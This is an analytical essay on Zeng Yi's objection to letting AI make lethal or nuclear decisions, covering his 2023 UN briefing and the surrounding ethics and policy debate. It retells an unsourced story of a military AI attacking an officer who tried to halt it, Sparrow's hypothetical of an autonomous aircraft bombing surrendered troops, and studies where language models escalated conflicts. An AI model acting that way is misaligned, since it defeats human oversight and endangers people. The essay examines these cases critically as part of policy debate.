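# Zeng Yi's objection to delegating lethal and nuclear decisions to AI

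## What Zeng Yi said at the Security Council and elsewhere

Zeng Yi (曾毅, also written Yi Zeng) is a Chinese artificial intelligence researcher who objects to letting AI decide whether to kill. He presented this objection to the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023, at the Council's first meeting on AI. He argued that AI should not directly make life-and-death decisions, that humans must control every weapon that uses AI, and that humans must make the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons. Many diplomats would agree, but Zeng's position deserves a closer look because he works on AI himself and bases his objection on the claim that present machines process information without understanding anything.

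The dispute is over delegation, which means letting a machine, rather than a human, decide whether to use force in a particular case. In decision support, a more modest use of AI, software sorts data, proposes targets or recommends an action, and a human formally decides. An officer who approves each recommendation within seconds decides only in name, so the line between the two depends on what the human actually does. This is why people talk about human control, meaning a person's real ability to understand, judge and stop a use of force.

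*Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can attack objects and people without further human intervention. States have not agreed on this or any other definition. They also disagree about how, and how much, humans must control the use of force, according to *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (朱, 乔 and 苏, 2023), a Chinese study of the coalitions in the UN talks. The study finds the sharpest division between a group of developed countries led by the United States and a coalition of thirteen developing countries.

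Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. AI can be used at many points before the launch decision. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, mentions processing early-warning data and even autonomous targeting as uses that could still leave people in the decision process.

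### Zeng's position and the meeting of 18 July 2023

Zeng was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation when he addressed the Council. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, lists him in an undated profile, *Yi Zeng*, as one of its non-resident senior fellows and as an expert for UNESCO and the World Health Organization. He also joined the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which grew out of a plan the Secretary-General announced at the July meeting. In China, he sits on a national committee for AI governance. He also founded the Defense AI and Arms Control Network, a group of experts on military AI.

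Sources from 2026 give different affiliations for Zeng. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) still described him as a researcher at the Academy's Institute of Automation. By July, a Chinese news site called him a chair professor at Renmin University of China and head of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

None of these posts made him a spokesman for China. The Council invited him under rule 39 of its procedure, which covers outside experts, and he opened by offering his "personal view". The Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke separately. In the Chinese-language record, the UN Security Council's *第九三八一次会议* (2023), Zhang asks the international community to ensure that machines do not kill autonomously and that humans can press the stop button at critical moments. That is close to Zeng's position, but Zeng wanted humans to make the decision themselves,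 not just be able to interrupt the machine.

The United Kingdom, which held the Council's presidency, had convened the debate. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, briefed the members before Zeng. According to the English record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Guterres sided with the many experts who want to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that lack human control. His forthcoming policy brief would ask states to conclude, by 2026, a binding treaty prohibiting systems that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. On nuclear weapons, he urged states to agree that humans must stay in control and that no government should ever give this up.

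The Secretary-General had stated most of Zeng's practical conclusions a few minutes earlier. Zeng added a reason for them based on the nature of the technology.

Clark also spoke about the nature of the technology, but drew a different lesson from it than Zeng did. He told the Council that developers do not understand their own systems, and that a system may show subtle faults after release that nobody found during development. He proposed measurement as the remedy. Humans go through evaluation and on-the-job testing before they take up critical work, for instance in the emergency services or the military, and Clark asked why AI should not do the same. He did not address who should decide to fire. Tests could in principle justify trusting a machine more over time, but Zeng named no test that would justify letting it decide to kill.

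### The speech

Zeng began with security uses of AI that he supports. He argued that military AI and AI for peace and security are closely related but differ in important ways, and that governments should use AI to detect disinformation and misunderstanding between countries and to defend networks, not to attack them.

Zeng argued that current AI systems, including generative ones, seem intelligent but have "no real understanding", so nobody can trust them as responsible agents to help humans make decisions. His first example was autonomous weapons. He conceded that the world had not reached a broad enough consensus on them, but he was sure that nobody should use AI "directly to make life-and-death decisions for humans." His second example was diplomacy. He said governments should not automate negotiations with one another, because AI might exploit and amplify human weaknesses such as deception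 and distrust.

Zeng's premise most likely means that AI may supply information for a decision but may not take the place of the person who answers for it. This reading emphasizes his phrase "responsible agents". Taken literally, the premise would also rule out decision support, since he denied that AI can be trusted even to *help* with decisions. He cannot have meant quite that, because a few sentences later he recommended using generative AI "to assist us", so long as nobody trusts it to replace human decision-making. The word "directly" in his sentence about life and death also supports the first reading, because it leaves room for a machine to play an indirect part, such as finding a target when a soldier decides whether to strike.

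Zeng then said that humans must control *all* AI-enabled weapon systems, and that the control has to be "adequate, effective and responsible". This rule covers more than lethal autonomous weapons. It also applies to a missile with AI in its guidance and to a drone that recognises vehicles but waits for an operator's order. Zeng did not define the three adjectives, but he gave cognitive overload as one example of how control could fall short. An operator who faces more alerts, images and recommendations than anyone could weigh still has formal authority over the weapon, but may exercise no judgement. By giving this example, Zeng committed himself to a stricter standard than human approval of each strike.

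He also wanted to prevent the proliferation of AI-enabled weapons because he thought people were very likely to abuse the technology or use it maliciously. This worry is separate from his objection to delegation, since he would also object to a militia flying AI-guided drones under close human control.

He then argued that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. In the near term, he said, humanity has found no way to protect itself from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and such an AI would not know what humans, life and death are. In the long term, he said, nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind. He proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, where experts could reach agreement more easily than states.

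Near the end of his remarks, Zeng turned to nuclear weapons. A boy had once asked him whether an AI-assisted nuclear bomb could save lives by blowing up or pushing aside an asteroid headed for Earth. Zeng thought the idea scientifically doubtful and very risky for now, but he preferred it to using AI in a nuclear war, since its purpose would at least be to protect humanity. He said that "humans should always maintain and be responsible for final decision-making" on nuclear use, and repeated the established formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

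The asteroid story does little to support the rule, because it contrasts a good purpose with a bad one, and the question of who decides would arise in both cases. Zeng introduced the rule with the words "in my view" and offered no argument specific to the nuclear case. The word "final" leaves open a role for AI in warning, analysis and planning. "Always" sets no time limit, although his premise about understanding concerned only current examples of AI. Whether a premise about today's machines can support a permanent rule is a question about his reasoning as a whole. The presidents of China and the United States later agreed on a very similar principle, in November 2024, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) recounts.

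### Two versions of the text

Zeng published the briefing under his own name on his research centre's website and, on 19 July 2023, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The argument follows the same order as in the UN record and the nuclear sentence is almost identical, but the sentence on life and death is worded differently. In Zeng (2023), *AI for the good of international peace and security*, he writes that AI must not "directly make decisions leading to the destruction of human life".

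Decisions that lead to the destruction of human life are a narrower category than life-and-death decisions. On the natural reading, they are decisions to kill, whereas life-and-death decisions also include a hospital's choice of which patient gets the last ventilator and a rescue service's choice of which boat to reach first. The difference hardly matters for weapons, because both wordings cover an order to strike a person, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to quote Zeng against AI in medicine. The phrase "for humans" in the UN record is also ambiguous, since it could mean decisions about humans or decisions on their behalf. The Chinese record has 为人类, "on behalf of humans", but Zeng spoke in English, so this shows only how a UN translator understood him.

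The other changes are small. The published text requires "sufficient" human control, where the UN record has "adequate". It also describes the danger of automated diplomacy as potentially catastrophic, but omits the explanation about deception and distrust. Neither version mentions efficiency.

### The draft principles of 2022 and the commission of 2025

In November 2022, eight months before the briefing, Zeng's Defense AI and Arms Control Network published fifteen draft *Principles on Military Artificial Intelligence* for comment. Several passages of his speech resemble them. Principle 5 calls for meaningful human control and for avoiding cognitive overload, and Principle 12 concerns proliferation. Principle 4 calls for an outright ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, but Zeng did not call for one at the Security Council. He noted the lack of consensus on these weapons and fell back on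 what he considered clear regardless of it.

He may have been fitting his words to an audience of states that disagreed. The two positions are also compatible, since a ban on machines deciding to kill would remove most of what people want from a lethal autonomous weapon. But banning a class of weapons requires an agreed definition of that class, which states do not have and the draft does not offer. Banning the decision instead would avoid the need for a definition, but someone would have to establish for each strike whether a human really decided.

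On nuclear weapons, by contrast, the draft is weaker than the speech. Principle 14 requires only that AI-enabled systems in fields such as chemical and nuclear weapons follow the existing norms of those fields, and it reserves no decision for humans. The draft also assumes that armed forces will use AI for defence. It calls for trustworthy assistance from military AI, decisions that humans can understand, trained personnel and a way to trace responsibility. All of this fits the reading of the speech in which Zeng accepts decision support. The principles are a group's text that its experts can revise by consensus, so they show what Zeng was willing to sponsor, which may differ in detail from what he would write alone.

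That caution applies even more to the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023. Byung-se Yun chaired it, and Zeng was one of its seventeen commissioners. The chair and commissioners take joint responsibility for the views and recommendations in its *Responsible by Design* (2025), but Zeng is not listed on the drafting committee or among the workstream leads. The members ranged from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, to Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, so a text that both could accept was bound to be a compromise.

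In the foreword, Yun promises "redlines on AI involvement in nuclear decision-making", consistent with what Zeng had told the Council. The commission's general approach is more permissive in tone than his speech. It treats military AI as a source of opportunities as well as risks, and wants armed forces and developers to build legal and ethical compliance into systems from the earliest stage of design. Zeng put his name to that approach, but it would be a mistake to quote any particular sentence of the commission's text as his.

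### Later statements, and the Weibo posts

Since the briefing, Zeng has continued to warn about AI, mostly in general terms. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese state news agency, reported that participants at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2025 widely agreed that life-and-death decisions should stay in human hands. It quoted others on this point, but the only remark it reported from Zeng was that AI is a mirror that shows humanity whether its own choices are responsible.

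Zeng spoke more directly about weapons in a lecture at Peking University on 5 November 2025. According to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, he repeated that today's AI processes information without genuine understanding, and called for a measured approach to using it in high-risk settings. In the discussion afterwards, he told a story that he said was true. Someone had instructed a military AI system to eliminate its targets at all costs, and when an officer tried to stop the process, the system classed him as an obstruction and tried to attack him. Zeng did not give a country or date, and without a source the story cannot count as evidence about real weapons. It closely resembles one that Tucker Hamilton, an American air force colonel, told in 2023 and then withdrew, explaining that it had been a thought experiment.

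Zeng made his most sweeping statement on 4 July 2026, again at the World Peace Forum, as the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). He argued that AI should assist humans as a tool and not replace their decisions, and that no one will ever build an AI that is safe with mathematical certainty, which "means never use AI to help you make decisions" (translated from Chinese). The tension in his earlier statements between letting AI assist and keeping it from deciding is stronger here, because he rules out even help with decisions. His reason also changed, from the 2023 objection that machines do not understand to the objection that nobody can guarantee their safety, which might remain true of a machine that understood perfectly well. Zeng was speaking of AI in general, and the Guancha report doesn't mention weapons or nuclear command.

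On Weibo, the Chinese social network, Zeng is supposed to have rejected efficiency (效率) as a reason for handing such decisions to machines. Web searches in Chinese and English, which did not include Weibo's own search function, found no post of his on weapons, nuclear command or efficiency, and no news report of one. The argument that AI should decide because it is faster, more accurate or cheaper than people is a serious one, and Zeng may well have an answer to it. But the speech, the draft principles and the later statements described here do not contain one, so none should be attributed to him.

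## Why Zeng says a human must decide, and whether the reasons hold

Zeng gave the Security Council a conclusion and part of a reason for it, all within a few sentences. Here is the argument in full, including what he left out:

1. Present AI systems process information without understanding it. (Stated.)
2. Whatever does not understand life and death cannot be a responsible agent. (Half stated. Zeng tied responsibility to understanding in general. Only later, in a passage on human extinction, did he say that AI would not know what life and death are.)
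3. Only a responsible agent may decide to kill someone. (Supplied.)
4. So present AI systems may not decide to kill anyone. (Stated, without the word "present".)

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it depends heavily on the supplied premise. People already let things that are not responsible agents settle matters of life and death. An implanted defibrillator, for example, shocks a failing heart without anyone approving the shock. If that is acceptable and a machine's decision to fire is not, killing must be special in some way that Zeng did not explain.

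### What a competent machine might still lack

"Understanding" could mean a grasp of the situation. The laws of war require attackers to tell fighters from civilians, and Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, gives examples that a simple classifier would get wrong, such as insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry rifles. The Red Cross's guidance on when a civilian becomes a lawful target is also hard to apply. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, explains that the civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other. Judging this takes some knowledge of tactics, causes and motives. Asaro contrasts it with chess, whose rules need no interpretation.

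Understanding of this kind shows in how well a system performs, so the premise weakens as AI improves, and it has already weakened. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known system could weigh incompatible legal perspectives and learn from them. Language models can now set out opposing readings of a legal text on request, though that is much easier than judging a figure with a rifle through a drone's camera.

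Zeng seems to have meant that AI does not grasp what is at stake when a person dies. In *AI for the good of international peace and security*, he writes that AI systems "do not have an understanding of human life or death". He also told the Council that it was misleading for chatbots to write "I think" when there is no "I" in the model. If he is right, the deaths would mean nothing to a weapon even if it identified every target correctly. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, goes further and holds that machines "by their very nature" can never understand the importance of life. Zeng's premise would then hold however much the technology improved, but Heyns asserts this claim rather than arguing for it. Neither Heyns nor Zeng names anything a machine could do that would count as evidence of such understanding.

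It is also unclear whether armies require this of people. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) points out that nobody requires soldiers to consider the gravity of their actions each time they pull a trigger. At most they consider whether the target is legal, and some act out of hatred. The natural reply is that a soldier's capacity to stop and think about what he is doing is what counts, even if he rarely uses it. Philosophers dispute this too. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons, but *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects their argument and concludes that such weapons are not morally problematic in principle. If an unused capacity matters, it is probably because a person who has it can show mercy or answer afterwards for what he did.

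### Who answers for the killing

Zeng moved from AI's lack of understanding to its lack of responsibility with the words "of course". The best support for that step is Robert Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons with child soldiers in *Killer Robots* (2007). A child can plan and kill, and may be a more reliable assassin than a bomb dropped from a great height, but does not grasp the full moral dimensions of killing and so cannot see why punishment should follow. Sparrow thinks even a machine with tactical knowledge far beyond any human's would not be responsible for what it did.

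His main argument is that nobody else would be responsible either. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent, and they may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns will also make choices that nobody programmed, so blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

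Sparrow thinks that the more the aircraft really chooses its own target, the less fair it is to blame the commander who launched it. The commander took a risk, as an artillery officer does when shells may fall wide, but a shell does not pick its target. Holding the machine responsible would require being able to punish it, and punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move people to sympathy. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. Sparrow concludes that there is a responsibility gap, meaning that no one can fairly be held responsible for a death the machine causes. He thinks fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible, because otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin, and so he thinks it is wrong to use these weapons.

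Zeng cannot simply adopt this argument, because the gap arises only for machines whose choices are in some sense their own, and he described AI systems as information-processing tools. If they are tools, an officer who launches one is responsible for the result, just as if the officer had fired artillery. Sparrow says the same about the weapons that existed in 2007. Zeng's insistence that AI understands nothing therefore makes it easier to say who is responsible for what it does. Zeng would do better to argue that some tools are too unpredictable for their users to answer for. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, sees obstacles to convicting an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine that the operator cannot understand, and legal difficulties in making its programmers pay compensation.

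Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that people who deploy even a half-autonomous machine would still be responsible for what it does. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in and around Uganda, is responsible for what his child soldiers did, because anyone who arms people who lack the competence to use weapons properly is at least negligent. Generals and politicians who send out robots, they argue, are responsible in the same way.

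Simpson and Müller then divide the blame as engineers do for a bridge. A public authority sets the required reliability, the engineer builds to it, and drivers respect the weight limit. When a bridge falls, one of them has usually failed to do their part, but if a flood expected once in 300 years brings it down, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller accept that robots would sometimes kill civilians without anyone being to blame, just as a good malaria drug might make one patient in a thousand hallucinate.

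Other writers would keep a person answerable for everything the machine does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, relies on the military chain of command, which already spreads responsibility over many people. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", in which someone of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance. This meets Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the officer has volunteered, although accepting responsibility for decisions he cannot foresee makes him liable for the harm more than it makes him guilty of it.

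These replies identify someone who is responsible for sending the machine, but they do less well at identifying someone responsible for choosing a particular victim. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives have a right to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Under Simpson and Müller's scheme, the relatives might get an error rate instead. Whether an error rate is enough depends on the premise Zeng left out.

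### Authority, dignity and the wish to live

Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, defends almost exactly that premise. He argues that military authority runs from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and that at each level a responsible human takes on both the power to use force and the duty to answer for it. An officer may delegate this authority to another responsible human, whom he must then supervise, but not to a machine. Asaro finds the same requirement implicit in the laws of war, which oblige combatants to weigh lives against military aims as well as to identify lawful targets.

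This argument describes today's armies and law persuasively, but it is weaker as proof that they could not be different. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions assumed combatants would be human because there was no other kind, so their assumption is poor evidence that they considered machines and decided against them.

Heyns, who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, offers a deeper reason, human dignity. He compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. A legislature that orders death for everyone who meets certain criteria condemns people whose cases no judge has weighed, and someone who programs or activates an autonomous weapon likewise decides in the abstract about people he has never considered. The target becomes an object to destroy and loses any hope of mercy. As an example of such mercy, Heyns recalls Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a crippled Allied bomber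 in December 1943 and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down.

An obvious reply is that the victim dies either way. Heyns answers that knowing a machine may one day kill you affects your dignity while you are alive. But the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher's critique, which Sharkey discusses, implies that people under drones and remotely controlled missiles live with a similar dread. *Robots and Respect* (2016) likewise calls the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Koch, in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, asks whether precise weapons that kill at once might be an improvement in dignity.

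The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises a practical difficulty in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). Armed forces will probably prefer weapons that can switch between remote control and autonomy. When such a weapon kills someone, only its operators will know whether the death was an affront to dignity. Baker grants that an unseen wrong is still a wrong, like that of a peeping Tom who is never caught, but he thinks it is an uncomfortably intangible basis for regulating war.

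Simpson and Müller ask what the people at risk would choose. They start with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, for a total of 40 expected deaths. A policy that cut the total to 11 by raising the risk for one million of them to 1 in 100,000 would be unfair to that million. Critics say that robots similarly protect one country's soldiers at the expense of another country's civilians.

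Simpson and Müller reply that the danger from robots should be compared with the danger those civilians already face from human troops. If robots would kill fewer civilians unjustly, using robots resembles a policy that removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million. The expected number of deaths under that policy is 10, and nobody is worse off, although some people gain more than others. The argument holds only if robots are less dangerous to civilians than human troops are, and Simpson and Müller add that the risk must be as low as technology allows.

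For civilians, this seems right. A woman in a besieged town who could choose between a human gunner and a machine half as likely to hit her house would choose the machine, and it would be strange to tell her that her dignity forbids it. But the argument does not apply to enemy soldiers, whom the gunner and the machine may both lawfully kill. Simpson and Müller say that combatants have no complaint, while much of Heyns's case is about combatants. Mercy like Stigler's also saves lives, and a machine that attacked whenever the law allowed would kill people whom human soldiers let go. However, that could be a fault in the machine's instructions. Heyns himself grants that a robot could hold its fire until someone shot at it, because it has no fear for its life.

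Dignity is an odd argument to make on Zeng's behalf, since the word appears in neither version of his briefing. Baker noticed that China's written submissions to the UN talks contained essentially all the standard objections to autonomous weapons except dignity. Sharkey thinks there are strong reasons for a ban but advises its supporters not to rely on dignity alone. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* lists other grounds, including proliferation, arms races and failures that cascade at machine speed.

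### A machine that errs less than any human

Objections to delegation can be contingent, on the grounds that AI is not good enough yet, or categorical, on the grounds that no machine should decide, however good it is. Koch observes that people appeal to dignity because it yields a categorical rule, which new technology cannot overturn. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, who favour regulation, complain in *Taming the Killer Robot* that campaigners for a ban treat the technology's present immaturity as if armed forces could never overcome it.

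On the reconstruction above, Zeng would object even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than any human soldier but understood no more than a thermostat, because it would still not be a responsible agent. If he wanted understanding only as a safeguard against mistakes, he would have to withdraw his objection to such a weapon. Improving accuracy would therefore not be enough to answer his argument.

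If the weapon also came to understand life and death as well as people do, and could be held responsible for what it does, Asaro would still object, because he requires a responsible *human*. So would Heyns, who would refuse to let computers sit as judges even if lawyers could not tell their rulings from human ones. Zeng's stated reasons would not apply to such a weapon. His objection is therefore contingent, though it depends on what the weapon understands rather than, as most contingent objections do, on how well it performs.

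This leaves his nuclear rule without enough support, because he said that humans should "always" make the final decision. He could claim that machines will never understand, but he would need an argument for that. In July 2026 he added that nobody will build an AI that is safe with mathematical certainty, but this doesn't help, because no president or general meets that standard either.

A better defence starts from Asaro's suggestion that a machine which outperforms people should advise them. This seems to waste the machine's advantage. Suppose that, of every 1,000 civilians it observes, the machine wrongly marks one for attack, while its operator, judging alone, would wrongly mark 20. An operator who follows his own judgement whenever the two disagree raises the number to 20, and one who always defers to the machine makes no difference.

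But this assumes that the human can order strikes the machine has advised against. A human who can only veto strikes cannot add a wrongful killing and may prevent one. The veto takes time and lets some lawful targets escape. Where a wrongful attack is much worse than a missed one, it makes sense to require human consent even if the machine makes better decisions than people do. A nuclear launch seems the clearest case, unless deterrence requires otherwise. Zeng did not make this argument, but it is a better reason for his "always" than his premise about understanding.

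### Whether AI may help

Asaro wants machines to advise the humans who make decisions. Zeng seems to want the same, but his wording makes this unclear. In the UN Security Council's record, he says that AI cannot be trusted to help with decisions, and a few sentences later he recommends generative AI as an assistant. He contradicted himself if assisting includes helping people decide.

The most charitable reading distinguishes an adviser from an instrument. An adviser vouches for his advice, so people can ask for his reasons, rely on his word, and blame him if he was careless. Someone who uses an instrument, such as a map, remains responsible for the route. On this reading, Zeng denied that AI can be an adviser but accepted it as an instrument. This is easier to see in his published text, where he denies that AI systems are "responsible agents that can help humans", which emphasizes the kind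 of helper they are. The reading also explains why he complained, between the two remarks, about chatbots that write "I suggest", since that wording invites people to treat them as advisers.

The reading removes the contradiction, and it works well for a summary of a report that an official can open and check. It works less well when people use a machine because they cannot do the checking. Sparrow described research on cockpit displays in which AI interprets the radar data and shows the pilot icons for whether each object is friend or foe, how much of a threat it is and its likely path. The display makes no explicit suggestion, but the pilot has to rely on it as he would on a trusted colleague. Sparrow doubts that the pilot is responsible if the display is wrong, even though a human made the final decision.

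So the distinction depends more on whether the human can question the machine's output than on how the machine presents it. Asaro says this requires time to deliberate, suitable training, enough information, and accountability for the result. Without these, he thinks, a person who approves targets may be no better than an automaton. Zeng's warning about cognitive overload suggests that he would agree. With these conditions added, Zeng's position is consistent, but it rules out much of the decision support that armed forces want, because they often want it for use when nobody has time to check the output.

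## The case for letting AI choose targets, and the replies

Armed forces want AI to choose targets, or at least do most of the choosing, because they expect it to do the job better than people. If a machine would hit fewer civilians, or stop a missile that a human would miss, then some people will die because Zeng's rule requires a human to decide. This efficiency argument doesn't answer his point that a machine is not a responsible agent. Supporters of delegation make separate claims about accuracy, speed and competition between states.

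### Accuracy

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not fear for its life, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, and it does not want revenge when a comrade dies. It could also combine more sensor data than a person can follow. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned strike against rules drawn from the laws of war and block any that broke them. He expected robots to do better than people in narrow, well-defined missions, but not to be perfect.

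Arkin also thought that machines could avoid the human habit of forcing new information to fit an expectation. His example was the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

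The weak point in Arkin's proposal is that the governor applies its rules to whatever the sensors and classifiers report. If a classifier labels a school bus as a troop carrier, the governor will let the strike go ahead. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how such errors could happen. AI systems are often brittle, meaning that their performance drops quickly in conditions their training data did not cover, even when a human would consider the change irrelevant. A weapon tested only in temperate Europe might do worse in the tropics, and repeated tuning to the test conditions could worsen its performance even in landscapes that were part of its training. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles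 in a desert.

War makes brittleness worse because the enemy tries to create conditions the weapon has never encountered. Every copy of a model also has the same faults, whereas soldiers in unfamiliar conditions don't all make the same mistake. These problems are reasons for testing and for limits on where a weapon may operate, but they don't show that Arkin's standard can't be met, and the objection will weaken as AI improves.

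Even a machine that meets his standard could wrongly kill more people than the humans it replaces. Suppose, with invented figures, that human analysts pick 1,000 targets and get 150 wrong, an error rate of 15%. A machine lowers the rate to 10%, but it also makes targeting easier, so the army now picks 3,000 targets and gets 300 wrong, twice as many as before. At these rates, the machine reduces the number of errors only if the army picks fewer than 1,500 targets.

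So a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer mistakes. The example does not show that AI has increased wrongful deaths in any real war, and it leaves out any benefit from the 1,850 additional correct picks, which might shorten the fighting. Human analysts would have made 450 mistakes if they had picked 3,000 targets, so part of the blame belongs to the commanders who wanted so many. But it is realistic to assume that AI lets an army pick targets with fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using an AI targeting system called Maven, needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than two thousand support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

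The example is also a problem for Simpson and Müller's defence of robots, which depends on civilians being safer than they would be with human troops. The risk to civilians in a besieged town depends on how many mistaken strikes land there. If the machine's owner strikes three times as often, they may be worse off even though each strike is more accurate.

### Speed

A warship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a swarm of drones could pose dozens of such threats at once. If a human has to approve every shot, some of these threats will get through. For this reason, navies long ago installed guns that fire automatically once the crew has switched them on.

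The usual reply is that people can decide in advance when to switch the system on, what area it covers and what kinds of object it may attack. This is still delegation, since no human decides on each shot. Zeng could probably accept it when the target is a missile, because a missile has nobody aboard and shooting it down is not a decision to kill.

An automated defence system can still kill people by mistake. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 involving the American Patriot missile defence system. Failures in its automated tracking, and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, contributed to the deaths of three people. So did the organisation's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Limits set in advance protect people only if someone keeps checking that they still fit the situation.

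It is much harder to set limits in advance for a weapon that targets people. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and crashes into them, looks for a signal that few civilian objects give off. No comparable signal distinguishes a fighter from a farmer with a rifle. Yet in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) count at least fourteen models of such single-use attack drones whose specifications suggest that they can track or attack individual people on their own. Heyns's complaint applies to these drones, because whoever sets their limits decides about people he has never considered.

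Speed also matters less in attack, because the attacker usually chooses when to strike. Jamming is a better reason for autonomy there, because it can cut the link between a drone and its operator, who then can't approve the strike. But an operator can choose the target while the link still works and let the drone steer itself for the last stretch, so that a human has still decided whom to strike. The hard case is a drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target. Zeng's rule would require it to give up the attack.

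### Competition

Some armed forces might accept that drawback if their enemies accepted it too. According to the competition argument, a state that waits for humans to decide will lose to one that does not. Military plans make this worry plausible. In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues reported that China and Russia had said they would start automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030, and that the United States intended to start sooner. Even a general who agrees with Zeng may see no safe way to act on that view alone.

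Critics reply that winning individual fights faster can make everyone less safe. An autonomous patrol on a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and fire back before any officer knew. There is also some evidence about AI that advises at a higher level. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, although they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. A later study of twelve models found similar dangers and no improvement from better reasoning. Those models are also old now, and neither study involved picking targets on a battlefield.

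Simmons-Edler and colleagues grant nearly all of Arkin's case by assuming that autonomous weapons obey basic military ethics and do not increase civilian casualties in a given war. They still expect more wars, because a government that sends machines loses fewer soldiers and faces less political backlash for attacking. As with strikes in the targeting example, more wars could mean more civilian deaths overall even if no single war kills more civilians. But this forecast could be wrong if the same weapons also made countries harder to invade. Saving soldiers' lives also seems to be a benefit, even if it makes war more likely.

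The competition argument shows that restraint puts a state at a disadvantage if it acts alone, not that delegation is desirable. If both sides would prefer that humans decide, they have a reason to sign a treaty, provided each can check on the other. Fujimoto and Benz explain why checking is difficult. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. AI has no such signature, because a drone that waits for an operator may differ only in its software from one that doesn't, and its owner can change that software overnight. The competition argument is therefore hardest to answer where rivals have no means of verification, and at present they have very few.

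### What a human's approval is worth

Governments often try to avoid the choice by letting AI do the work and having a human approve the result. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "human-in-the-loop", which once suggested hands-on remote control, increasingly means someone presses a "go" button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

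Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to see how readily people defer to AI. (Horowitz later served with Zeng on the commission on military AI.) Each participant saw ten aircraft, one at a time, and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch answers. After advice from the AI, the probability of switching was 19% among people least familiar with AI, 29% among those with middling familiarity and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

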